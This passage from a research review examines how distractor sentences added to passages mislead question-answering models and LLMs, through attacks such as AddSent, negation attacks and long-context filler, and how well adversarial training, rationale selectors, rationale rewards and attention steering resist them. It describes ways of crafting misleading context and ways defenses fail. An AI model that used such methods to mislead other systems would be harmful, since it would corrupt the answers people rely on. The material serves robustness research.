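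Du and colleagues connect the losses to earlier research on a bias towards certain positions that models learn in training, but they did not test that explanation. Masking may also do harm itself. Llama lost 50 points on HumanEval with masked filler but only 19.4 with visible blank spaces. If length were the only problem, masking should not have made the result worse. The model's training had probably never included a gap like the one masking creates.

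The strongest evidence that length itself matters comes from a version without masking. Du and colleagues put the blank spaces before the information, which kept it next to the question and added no rival answer. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

Larger commercial models did better in the tests with blank spaces. GPT-4o's score did not fall on adding numbers and fell by at most 8.5 points on any other task. Claude's MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, but random guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude probably often failed to choose an option. Claude's published results for adding numbers are identical to its HumanEval results, which suggests a copying error. Du and colleagues could run the masking test only on the two small open models. Newer models may be less sensitive to length, since GPT-5.5's average stayed steady with 10,000 tokens of made-up words.

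This result means that classifying failures in long contexts requires another control, in which the model receives the passage with neutral filler of the same length as the distractor. If the model also fails with the filler, the distractor's meaning may not be the cause. This control matters much less when the distractor is a single sentence.

A two-step prompt can help explain the remaining failures. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant information from the long context, then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only that copy. On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. When a failure disappears this way, the model could find the right text but did not use it properly in the long prompt.

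### Can attention weights show what a model ignored?

A low attention weight on a word does not reliably mean that the model ignored it, so inspecting the weights is not enough to tell which words the model used.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, using text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. One measure is the gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word. The other is how much the output changes when the word is removed. The main model in the paper reads a text in both directions with a recurrent network, which updates its internal state word by word, and then applies attention to the results.

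They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

On the CNN question-answering data, τ between attention and the gradient averaged 0.20. If there are no ties, the two measures put 60% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Attention agreed even less with the effect of removing words, with a τ of 0.16. The gradient and word removal generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

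This is probably because the recurrent network mixes information between words before applying attention. The position of "Elway" may already hold information from "Super" and "XXXIII", so attention to that position can also pass on information from those words. In a simpler model that processes each word separately, agreement between attention and the gradient on CNN rose to 0.48. Large language models mix information between positions in every layer, so the same difficulty arises when researchers use their attention weights to judge which words mattered.

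Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models. For a negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", and they found other weights that emphasised "was" but gave almost exactly the same prediction. They argued that if such different weights lead to the same output, a picture of the original weights can't show why the model produced it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but dispute this second argument. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text and did not show that any trained model would produce them. Finding another possible explanation also does not make the original one wrong.

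Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the original model's attention weights carry useful information by giving them to a simpler model that processes each word separately. The simpler model had to tell from hospital notes whether a patient had diabetes. Its F1 was 0.404 with equal weights on every word, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the original model's weights. With weights from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions, its F1 was 0.503. On a similar task about anaemia, though, those alternative weights worked as well as the original ones.

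Wiegreffe and Pinter did not test question answering, but they point out that in Jain and Wallace's results, shuffling the weights considerably affected the CNN question-answering model. The objection to changing weights may therefore be weaker for question answering, but the low correlations remain. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want to know which input words matter should use methods designed to measure that, such as integrated gradients. A later survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), says the debate over attention will probably continue.

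Attention is still a useful clue. Lee and colleagues found more attention on irrelevant words when answers were wrong, which was a good reason to investigate further. But a model can attend to a sentence and correctly reject it, and it can use a fact without attending to it directly if the information reaches the answer through other positions.

Altering the passage, as Longpre and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence because it directly tests how the passage affects the answer. If the experimenter replaces "John Elway" with "Dan Marino", then with "Brett Favre", and the model's answer changes to match each time, the model must have used the passage, whatever its attention weights were. The test also works on models whose weights are not public.

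An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the passage, or it may have processed the new name but still answered "Elway" because of its training. Testing it with an unrelated passage of the same length wouldn't settle this, since it would probably answer "Elway" in either case. Asking it separately for the name of the 38-year-old in the passage would show whether it can extract the name, but not whether it did so when answering the original question. Using invented players would be a closer test, because the model would have no answer from training that conflicts with the passage. If its answer still stayed the same whichever name the passage contained, it would be much more likely that the model was ignoring the passage.

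## Does training on adversarial examples make a model read better?

An obvious remedy for a model that takes its answers from distractors is to train it on passages that contain them. This usually raises its score under attack, but the model may have learned either to check whether a sentence fits the question or to recognise distractors by features unrelated to their meaning, such as their position. Distinguishing the two requires testing the model on a different kind of distractor.

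### Retraining BiDAF

Jia and Liang ran AddSent on SQuAD's training questions but skipped the workers' corrections because they would have cost too much. They trained one BiDAF model on the original and altered examples, and another on the original examples alone.

They tested both models on AddSent and on a variant called AddSentMod. It puts the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. The F1 scores were:

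| Test | Original training data | With AddSent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Both attacks alter the question's names, numbers and adjectives in the same way. A model that had learned to compare these details with the question should have resisted both. The retrained model resisted only AddSent, so Jia and Liang concluded that it had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the fake answers it had seen in training.

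The model probably didn't skip the final sentence of every paragraph, since some ordinary answers appear there and its score on unaltered paragraphs fell by only 0.7 points. It may have skipped only final sentences that closely resembled the question or contained a familiar fake answer. AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and the fake answers, so these scores don't show which change mattered more.

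### Varying the position and the fake answers

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, argued that the training examples had been too uniform. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts each distractor at a random place in the paragraph and draws its fake answer at random from all SQuAD training answers of the same type. This is meant to keep a model from recognizing the distractor by its position or its fake answer.

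They used a stronger version of BiDAF and made adversarial examples 20% of the training data. The table shows F1 for three kinds of training:

| Test | Original data | With AddSent | With AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 84.7 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| AddSent (sentence at the end) | 42.5 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| Sentence at the start | 41.5 | 52.0 | 77.5 |
| Sentence at a random place | 40.5 | 59.0 | 76.0 |
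| AddSentMod | 42.0 | 46.9 | 77.1 |

Moving the distractor sentence to the start lowered the score of the model trained with AddSent by 28 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5. Position was therefore the more important cue. When the distractor was in a random position, 77% of this model's remaining errors were still answers taken from it.

Wang and Bansal also tested the cues separately. A model trained with randomly placed distractors but a fixed set of fake answers lost 3.7 points when the fake answers changed, while one trained with varied fake answers lost 0.4 points.

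Another experiment tested whether the position of the distractor in training predicts where a model is vulnerable. A model trained with the distractor always in sixth place, near the end of a typical SQuAD paragraph, was expected to do much better when the test distractor was at the end than at the start. It scored 77.7 with the distractor at the end and 64.4 with it at the start. A model trained with the distractor in third place was expected to show a smaller difference, and it scored 75.5 and 72.8, respectively.

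Training on AddSentDiverse prevents a model from relying on these two cues. But every test in the table uses AddSent's rules for altering a question, so the results don't show whether the model would resist distractors made in another way. The model's score on ordinary questions fell slightly, so there is no sign that it reads better in general.

Wang and Bansal then marked each word in the question or passage that had a synonym or antonym in the other text. After adversarial training, the model with these marks scored 78.9 on AddSent and 84.5 on ordinary SQuAD. Without adversarial training, the marks raised the AddSent score only from 42.5 to 44.6, presumably because they did little to improve answers on ordinary training examples. The marks come from WordNet, as AddSent's antonyms do, so they may help less against other attacks.

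Most of this final model's errors on AddSent were of a different kind. About 64% were on questions it also got wrong without a distractor, and in 33% it took its answer from the distractor.

### Training with several distractors

In *Power in Numbers*, Marcus (2024) varied the number of distractors instead. GPT-3.5 wrote five distractors for each SQuAD question, following examples in the style of AddSent. Adding one distractor to the end of each passage lowered ELECTRA-Small's F1 score from 83.9% to 29.2%.

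Some of this loss may come from bad distractors. Marcus discarded sentences that contained the right answer, but no one checked whether the rest contradicted that answer. One question asked what committees in the Scottish Parliament are, compared to other systems. The added sentence called them "like elephants in the African savannah compared to other systems", which is absurd but answers the question. In a sample of 100 errors, 67 answers came from distractors about a different subject, and 29 came from distractors that, like this one, kept some of the question's nouns.

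Marcus then trained five more models, with one to five distractors at the end of each passage. The model trained with one distractor scored 84.2% when the test passage also had one at the end, but only 34.4% when it had two. With one distractor at the start, it scored 24.1%, worse than the model with no adversarial training. These scores are what we would expect if the model had learned to ignore only the last sentence.

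The models trained with four or five distractors generalized better. Both scored above 75% with zero to five distractors at the end. They also scored above 70% with two to five at the start, where none had appeared in training, but below 40% with only one there.

Marcus could not explain this exception. The models may have learned to reject groups of similar sentences, since all the distractors for a question are variations on that question. They could still recognise a single distractor at the end by its position, but a single distractor at the start would have neither cue. This explanation fits the reported scores, but testing it would require several distractors that don't resemble each other.

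### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model may fail an adversarial test because its training data never included such cases, or because it can't learn to handle them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to separate these causes. They take a model trained on the original dataset, continue its training on a small number of adversarial examples, and test it again on new examples of both kinds. There are three main outcomes:

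- The adversarial score rises to about the level of the original score, which stays high. The original training data probably lacked variety.
- Neither score changes much. The model probably has a weakness that a few examples can't correct.
- The original score falls. The adversarial examples may follow a pattern that conflicts with the original data, and the model has adapted to it.

Liu and colleagues found all three outcomes in tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Adding "and true is true" lowered the score of a model called ESIM, but training it on 100 such examples closed over 90% of the gap without lowering its score on the original test. Training on misspelled words hardly helped.

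On a test of numerical reasoning, training on 100 examples closed the gap, but ESIM's score on the original test fell substantially. The model is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Three simple rules based on whether a sentence contains "more than" or "less than" answer 82% of the numerical test correctly, so the model had probably learned similar rules.

Adversarial SQuAD also gave the third outcome. Training BiDAF on 400 adversarial examples closed more than 60% of the gap between its original and adversarial scores, but lowered its score on the original data by 7%. QANet showed the same trend. Liu and colleagues suspect the models used the distractor's fixed position at the end of the passage. The 60% figure may be slightly too high, because Liu and colleagues reported the training setting that gave the best adversarial score.

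Closing the gap therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to read more carefully. The share closed is

share of gap closed = (adversarial score after − adversarial score before) / (original score before − adversarial score before)

By this formula, Jia and Liang's retraining closed 87% of the gap on AddSent but only 12% on AddSentMod. If they had tested only on AddSent, it would have looked as if adding a few missing examples to the training data could fix the problem.

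Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested the position explanation by shuffling the sentences of each AddOneSent passage. They inoculated ELECTRA-Small with random examples, with examples that contained a distractor, or with the examples on which its F1 had varied most during an earlier training run. The table gives F1:

| Inoculation | SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddOneSent, shuffled | TriviaQA |
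|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 700 with distractors | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 most variable | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

Between 47% and 60% of the gain remained after shuffling, so position seems to explain much of it, but not all. However, Chen and Tanrikulu took their training examples from the 1,787 they used for testing and describe no separate test set. Up to 39% of the test examples may therefore have appeared in training, and shuffling a passage doesn't change its answer. Scores on TriviaQA, which had no added distractors, fell in every case.

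### Training without distractors

Resisting distractors is stronger evidence of better reading when a model's training included no distractors. SQuAD 2.0 can provide such training. Its unanswerable questions closely resemble something in the passage, so a model has to notice small differences in names and details to reject them, and it needs the same skill to reject a distractor.

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, compared models trained on SQuAD 2.0 with models trained on the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer. They attacked answerable questions with one added sentence, much as AddOneSent does. The table shows F1 under attack:

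| Model | Original SQuAD training | SQuAD 2.0 training | SQuAD 2.0 training, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

Models trained on unanswerable questions gave fewer wrong answers under attack, although the training at first seems to make them worse. The attack turned 24.5% of all RoBERTa's answers from right to wrong after the original training, and 8.0% after training on SQuAD 2.0. In another 20.5% of cases, the model trained on SQuAD 2.0 switched from the right answer to "unanswerable".

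When Tran and colleagues forced the models to answer, all three scored 5 to 7 points higher than their counterparts. The training had helped them reject distractors, but they often rejected the right answer too. Forcing an answer isn't practical, because it requires knowing in advance that the passage contains one.

Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, suspected that models learn to rely on a question having at most one possible answer in the passage, and so label the question unanswerable when the passage contains a conflicting sentence. To correct this tendency in training, they added a second, artificial answer to about 20% of the answerable questions.

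They also changed how the model learns to decline. They trained it to give every possible answer a negative score when the question is unanswerable, and it declines if even the best score is negative. The usual method instead treats "no answer" as a special position in the text, which is scored against the possible answers.

They tested the models with an attack like AddOneSent and with a "negation attack", which makes the added sentence false by inserting "not", as in "found to the not east". The training contained neither. The table gives average F1 on answerable questions for BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT:

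| Training on SQuAD 2.0 | No attack | One added sentence | Negation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 83.3 | 55.4 | 29.7 |
| New scoring only | 80.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 |
| New scoring and second answers | 78.4 | 68.5 | 62.0 |

The second answers account for all of the improvement under attack. The new scoring instead helped the model recognise unanswerable questions unlike those in the training data. The full method lowered scores by 5 points on ordinary answerable questions but raised them by 5 on unanswerable ones.

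This is better evidence of transfer than a test on the same attack, but much of the gain may come from declining to answer less often. Tran and Kretchmar designed the negation attack to provoke wrong "unanswerable" responses. With one ordinary sentence added, their models averaged 68.5, close to the 67.6 that the same three models averaged in the 2023 study after training on the original SQuAD, although the two attacks were not identical. The new method seems mainly to restore performance lost through training on unanswerable questions, while keeping the ability to decline.

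Other training without distractors has had a modest effect. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) trained RoBERTa with small changes to the numbers that represent words, chosen to make the task harder. This raised the model's F1 on AddSent and AddOneSent by about 5%, and a version designed for reading comprehension added about 1% more. The gain can't come from learning the position or wording of distractors, because the training included none.

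### An almost closed gap on AddSent

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, whose error counts put negation and confused names first, report much larger gains. They trained ELECTRA on mixtures of ordinary SQuAD and AddSent examples, then added methods aimed at each of those errors. The table shows exact match:

| Model and training | SQuAD | AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| Small, no adversarial training | 78.2% | 54.0% |
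| Small, 20% AddSent | 62.9% | 66.6% |
| Small, 50% AddSent | 44.9% | 45.6% |
| Base, no adversarial training | 85.5% | 68.9% |
| Base, 20% AddSent | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Base, with negation training | 90.1% | 88.9% |
| Base, with name training | 90.7% | 89.9% |

The name training finds up to five other names, dates or places in the passage of the same type as the right answer. It then penalises the model for scoring them too highly:

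loss = −log [exp(S) / (exp(S) + exp(S₁) + … + exp(S_N))]

S is the model's score for the right answer, and S₁ to S_N are its scores for the alternatives. With one alternative, a score of 3 for the right answer and 1 for the alternative gives a loss of 0.13, while equal scores give 0.69. The model can therefore reduce the loss by scoring the right name further above similar ones. Using this loss improved on ordinary adversarial training by only 1.5 points, which could be chance because each method had few training runs.

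Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh did not test any of these models on an attack absent from training. They acknowledge this and suggest AddOneSent and other datasets for future work. They also made 715 training examples with other kinds of distractor, including paraphrases and negated statements. Adding these to the training data lowered the AddSent score from 66.6% to 63.5% for the small model and from 88.4% to 86.1% for the larger one, so they trained the best model without these examples. But varied examples are meant to help with unfamiliar attacks, and a test on AddSent alone can't show whether they did.

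The high scores may also come from test questions appearing in the training data. The paper doesn't explain how it separated the two. It lists 10,570 SQuAD examples in one training mixture, exactly the size of SQuAD's development set. The paper used that set for testing, and AddSent takes its questions from it. AddSent also has several versions of many questions, so even a random split of its examples could put the same question in both the training and test sets.

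If the training did include test questions, the model could have learned their answers, which would help explain why the larger model's score on ordinary SQuAD rose by 5 points to 90.7% exact match. That score looks high because Marcus gives the published F1 for this version of ELECTRA as 90.8%, and exact match is normally several points lower than F1. But the small model's score on ordinary SQuAD fell, which fits this explanation less well, so the overlap is still only suspected.

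Lee and colleagues took more care over this when they built NoisyInstruct, a training set of questions with or without distractors and with or without hints. They removed examples that were too similar to those in NoisyBench. However, they generated its hard negatives the same way as most of NoisyBench's, so a model might learn to recognise the style of those texts. The three question-answering datasets in NoisyBench are a better test of transfer because Lee and colleagues did not generate their hard negatives.

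## Can training direct a model to the right part of its context?

Adversarial training gives a model passages with distractors and the right answers, but doesn't show it which text to use. BiDAF seems to have learned to skip certain final sentences. Other researchers have tried to train the choice of text directly, and the oldest method makes that choice a separate step.

### How a rationale model works

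A rationale model consists of two networks, a selector and a predictor. It answers a question in three steps:

1. The selector reads the question and the whole context, and gives each sentence or token a score.
2. It keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to a fixed share of the text, and masks the rest.
3. The predictor answers from what remains.

In the Super Bowl example, the name "Jeff Dean" occurs only in the sentence about the Champ Bowl, so the predictor can't give that answer if the selector masks the sentence. Masked text can affect the predictor only indirectly, through the selector, which reads everything and may keep a distractor instead of the sentence with the answer.

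Usually nobody has marked which sentences the selector should keep, so it learns from whether the predictor answers correctly. One such model, called VIB after the "variational information bottleneck" it uses, learns by minimising

loss = average of [−log P(y | selected text)] + β × KL

Here P(y | selected text) is the probability the predictor gives to the right answer y, averaged over selections drawn at random according to the selector's probabilities. KL is a penalty for keeping too much or too little, and β sets its weight. For a sentence that the selector keeps with probability s, when the target share is π, the penalty is

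KL = s × log(s / π) + (1 − s) × log((1 − s) / (1 − π))

If π is 0.4, keeping a sentence with probability 0.4 adds no penalty, and keeping it with probability 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.55. Raising a sentence's probability above 0.4 therefore improves the training objective only if the sentence improves the predictor's answers enough to outweigh the penalty. Without the penalty, the selector could keep every sentence.

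This objective has no term for distractors. The selector is trained to identify useful text in ordinary passages, in the hope that it won't select distractors.

### Rationale models on five tasks

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested that hope on VIB and on SPECTRA, a rationale model that selects text without randomness. They compared both with an ordinary BERT that reads the full text. None of the three models was trained on attacks.

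Two of the five datasets ask for a judgement about a passage: whether it supports a claim (FEVER) or whether a proposed answer to a question is right (MultiRC). SQuAD asks for a span, and the last two ask whether a review is positive about a beer's appearance or a hotel's cleanliness. Adding random words or a random Wikipedia sentence cost the models only one or two points. Sentences designed to mislead did much more damage. The table gives accuracy, or F1 for SQuAD, before and after the attack, averaged over placing the sentence at the start and at the end:

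| Dataset | BERT, full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that rationale models are generally more robust on four of the five tasks because they lose fewer points under attack, but their scores under attack are less impressive. Selecting rationales clearly helped on the beer reviews, and it helped VIB on FEVER. On MultiRC, all three models scored within a point of each other under attack, not far above the 54.8% from always choosing the more common label. On SQuAD, the two rationale models lost less than BERT only because they started with lower scores, and both still scored below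 it under attack.

The SQuAD average also doesn't show how much the distractor's position mattered. VIB's F1 fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the distractor came last, but to 40.9 when it came first. AddOneSent, the usual test, always puts its distractor last, so it would have shown only the smaller drop. Chen and colleagues suspect that the selector learned from the dataset to favor certain positions.

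The share of text the selector kept may also matter. On SQuAD, it kept about 70% of the sentences. At that rate, it would keep four of the six sentences in a five-sentence passage with one distractor added, so it would drop the distractor only if it ranked that sentence in the bottom two. On the beer reviews, where selection worked best, the target was 10% of the tokens.

On the hotel reviews, the attack misled VIB's selector by adding sentences such as "My car is very filthy" to favourable reviews. The selector kept the adjective 98.5% of the time when the sentence about the car used "dirty" or "clean", compared with 50% for "old" or "new". It had learned to select words about cleanliness regardless of what they described. Cao and colleagues found much the same in models that matched keywords and paid little attention to whom a sentence was about. A selector also has to read the text, so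 it can have the same weakness as the model it is supposed to protect.

On FEVER, Chen and colleagues also checked what VIB had selected when the distractor came first:

| What the selector kept | Share of examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence but not the distractor | 32% | 91.1% |
| Both | 34% | 83.3% |
| The distractor but not the evidence | 22% | 73.6% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% |

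The selector worked as intended in only about a third of cases. Accuracy was highest in those cases, but the predictor was also right 77.7% of the time when it saw neither the evidence nor the distractor. Other sentences may have supported the claim, or the claim's wording may have revealed the answer. A right answer on FEVER is therefore weak evidence that the model found the right text.

### Teaching the selector what to leave out

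People can mark the sentences that contain the evidence, and an extra term in the loss can then reward the selector for keeping them. Training with these labels brought VIB's scores on unaltered text close to BERT's but did not make VIB more robust. On FEVER, VIB scored 81.4% under attack with the labels and 82.6% without them. Its selector kept the distractor in 88% of cases with the labels, up from 56% without them.

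Showing the selector text it should reject helped more. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalised the selector for keeping them. VIB's accuracy on FEVER under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, almost its score without an attack, and the selector kept the distractor in only 9% of cases. On MultiRC, accuracy under attack rose from 63.6% to 65.5%.

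This tests transfer, because the training sentences were unrelated to the passage, while the test sentences were designed to resemble the claim or question. The separate selection step seems to have helped, since a BERT model that learned to label the same sentences but still answered from the full text gained only 1.6 points of accuracy under attack on FEVER. Chen and colleagues report no such results for SQuAD, where position had caused the most trouble.

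Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, trained the selector on the attack itself. They added one attacked copy of every training example, with an AddSent sentence at a random place in the passage, and labelled each token as part of the attack or not. The model minimised

loss = answer error + λ₁ × selection error + λ₂ × amount of text kept

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two terms. The table gives scores on attacked test examples, in accuracy for MultiRC and FEVER and F1 for SQuAD:

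| Model and training | MultiRC | FEVER | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no attacked examples | 62.6 | 78.9 | 62.8 |
| BERT, one attacked copy of each example | 61.6 | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| BERT, ten attacked copies | 65.9 | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| BERT rationale model, attack labels | 66.2 | 87.7 | 83.1 |
| RoBERTa, no attacked examples | 76.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| RoBERTa, one attacked copy | 82.9 | 92.7 | 90.4 |
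| RoBERTa, ten attacked copies | 82.1 | 93.2 | 86.9 |
| RoBERTa rationale model, attack labels | 85.1 | 93.4 | 91.4 |

The rationale models scored 10.4 points higher on average than models trained without attacked examples. But ordinary models gained 8.0 points from training on one attacked copy of each example, so the selector and its labels added about 2.4. Some of that extra gain may come from the larger network, since a rationale model contains two copies of BERT or RoBERTa. The extra gain appeared in all six comparisons, and training an ordinary model on ten times as many attacked examples did not produce the same benefit.

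The selectors left out 94% to 99.8% of attack tokens on MultiRC and FEVER, but on SQuAD they left out only 72% with BERT and 84% with RoBERTa. Zhang and colleagues' claim that the models ignore over 90% of attack tokens is therefore true of the first two datasets but not of SQuAD. In all cases, the selectors kept at least 95% of the rest of the text. They had learned to recognise distractors, which is a different skill from finding the evidence.

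The figures may be lower on SQuAD because the selectors relied partly on bad grammar to reject distractor sentences. A program generated the training sentences and the test sentences for MultiRC and FEVER, and nobody corrected them. A selector could reject one of these, "6 thank-you cards did Helen send", for its grammar alone. Online workers had corrected the SQuAD test sentences, which would remove this cue, although the datasets differ in other ways too.

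Zhang and colleagues tested their method only against AddSent, and they acknowledge that it may not work against unknown attacks. The corrected SQuAD sentences are an easy test of transfer because they follow the same rules as the training sentences. Placing the training sentences at random kept the selector from relying on position, but it could still learn other patterns specific to AddSent. Retraining BiDAF had also looked successful until Jia and Liang tested the retrained model on AddSentMod.

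### Why human evidence labels help so little

Both studies found little benefit from human labels. When Zhang and colleagues trained the selector only on evidence that people had marked, it kept 60% to 92% of the attack tokens but at most 18% of the other tokens. They suggest that this happens because people mark the text most relevant to the question. A selector that imitates them by looking for text that resembles the question will therefore favour the AddSent distractor, which is designed to resemble the question.

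Combining human labels with attacked examples removed most of this problem but caused the selector to leave out evidence the model needed. In one MultiRC example, the question was how many thank-you cards Susan sent. The passage says that five friends came to her party and that she sent each of them a card. The selector left out the number of friends, and the model wrongly rejected "5". Across MultiRC, this BERT-based selector kept only 57.6% of the tokens that people had marked as evidence, while the one trained to remove attacks kept 98.6%.

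The combination still did better than attack labels alone for BERT on MultiRC, at 69.4% against 66.2%. With RoBERTa it did worse, at 82.5% against 85.1%, and on FEVER there was almost no difference. A small selection helps a person see what the model used, but it also makes every omission more harmful.

### Rewarding a language model for finding the helpful text

A language model that writes out its reasoning can select text to use by quoting it, so it doesn't need a separate selector. In their work on NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues trained models to do this with a Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE).

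During training, the model produces reasoning and an answer. It copies or paraphrases helpful information from the context and puts it between two markers. Another language model compares this information with a reference text and gives a reward if they match. The model gets a separate reward, called the outcome reward, for a correct final answer.

With an outcome reward alone, a model that finds the right sentence but then makes a mistake earns as little as one that follows a distractor. A model can also earn the full reward by recalling the answer without using the context. RARE distinguishes these cases by checking the text the model quotes.

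Lee and colleagues compared this training with three alternatives: a prompt designed to help models use documents in a long context, supervised fine-tuning on NoisyInstruct, and reinforcement learning with the outcome reward alone. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on the three question-answering datasets. Each cell gives the score with unrelated documents and then with hard negatives:

| Method | SealQA | MultihopRAG | Musique |
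|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 / 33.1 | 73.8 / 29.0 | 60.4 / 17.5 |
| Prompting | 42.1 / 30.0 | 72.7 / 31.0 | 61.9 / 22.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.2 / 13.1 | 55.6 / 26.0 | 28.7 / 16.2 |
| Outcome reward | 33.3 / 31.8 | 68.3 / 28.0 | 58.6 / 22.4 |
| Outcome reward and RARE | 37.6 / 36.7 | 72.4 / 32.0 | 63.2 / 20.5 |

With hard negatives, training with both rewards raised each score by 3.0 to 3.6 points. On Musique, prompting and the outcome reward alone did slightly better. With unrelated documents, training with both rewards lowered two of the three scores and raised the third. These effects are small compared with those of the hard negatives, which had lowered the model's scores on MultihopRAG and Musique by tens of points.

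With hard negatives, the published average over all eleven NoisyBench datasets rises from 24.6 to 33.4, an increase of 36%. The three question-answering datasets contribute only about a tenth of the points gained. The rest come from other kinds of task, such as GPQA, where the score rises from 20.8 to 36.8.

One published average is also either wrong or calculated from different scores. For unrelated documents, Lee and colleagues report an average of 55.5 after training with both rewards, 55% above the untrained model's 35.7. The harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that row is 44.6, which would be a 25% gain. The ordinary mean is 51.0, so using it instead of the harmonic mean wouldn't explain the published figure.

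Results for the other two models don't settle how much RARE adds. The table averages the three question-answering scores with hard negatives:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 18.4 | 48.3 |
| Prompting | 27.7 | 17.1 | 52.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.4 | 16.5 | 30.4 |
| Outcome reward | 27.4 | 36.1 | 51.4 |
| Outcome reward and RARE | 29.7 | 32.7 | 53.2 |

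The DeepSeek model improved most, but it did better on all three datasets without RARE. For the largest model, prompting worked nearly as well as training with both rewards. Lee and colleagues' claim that adding RARE consistently beats the outcome reward alone holds for their averages over eleven datasets but not for question answering.

RARE changed how the models reasoned. As training went on, the share of reasoning that followed a distractor fell, and the models earned more outcome reward than those trained without RARE. This suggests that they got better at finding the helpful text in the training examples. It doesn't show that their answers depended on that text, because RARE checks the quotation, and a model could quote the right sentence but still answer from memory. One way to test this would be to replace the answer in the context and see whether both the quotation and the model's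 answer change.

Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of supervised fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning from new examples. However, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, found that fine-tuning followed by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers generally raised accuracy when prompts contained an injected distractor task.

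### Steering attention

Some methods change a model's attention without retraining the model. Since the weights must still add up to 1, giving a chosen piece of text more attention takes it from everything else. If the text's share of attention is a, and the change multiplies its weight by c before the weights are rescaled, the new share is

new share = c × a / (c × a + 1 − a)

For a passage that receives 10% of the attention, multiplying its weight by 9 raises its share to 50%.

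*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes several methods that direct a model's attention to chosen text. PASTA lowers the weight of everything except the chosen text in some of the model's attention heads. SpotLight acts on all heads and ensures that the chosen text receives at least a target share of attention. These methods make models follow instructions more closely, but the person using them knows where the instructions are. In question answering, the model has to find the right passage itself.

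*Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) addresses this difficulty. It reports that raising attention on the relevant text could reduce distraction, but notes that nobody can label the relevant text in ordinary use. Its method learns vectors, called focus directions, that change how certain heads distribute their attention. In training, where the relevant text is known, the method minimises

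loss = −(1 / |R|) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ

Wᵢⱼ is the attention from token i of the answer to token j of the relevant text, and |R| is the number of tokens in the answer. If half of each answer token's attention goes to the relevant text, the loss is −0.5. The lowest possible value is −1.

The method then relies on the heads to find the relevant text for new questions. This could fail when a distractor resembles the question, because the heads might treat it as evidence and attend to it even more. The loss also rewards attention rather than correct answers, so lowering it doesn't guarantee better answers.

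Activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal state, can also disrupt attention. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found that in contexts of about 100 to 360 tokens, a head's attention was concentrated on a small set of tokens, typically no more than 15. Steering often drew attention away from that set, and the effect grew with steering strength. The paper proposes removing the part of the steering vector that causes this shift.

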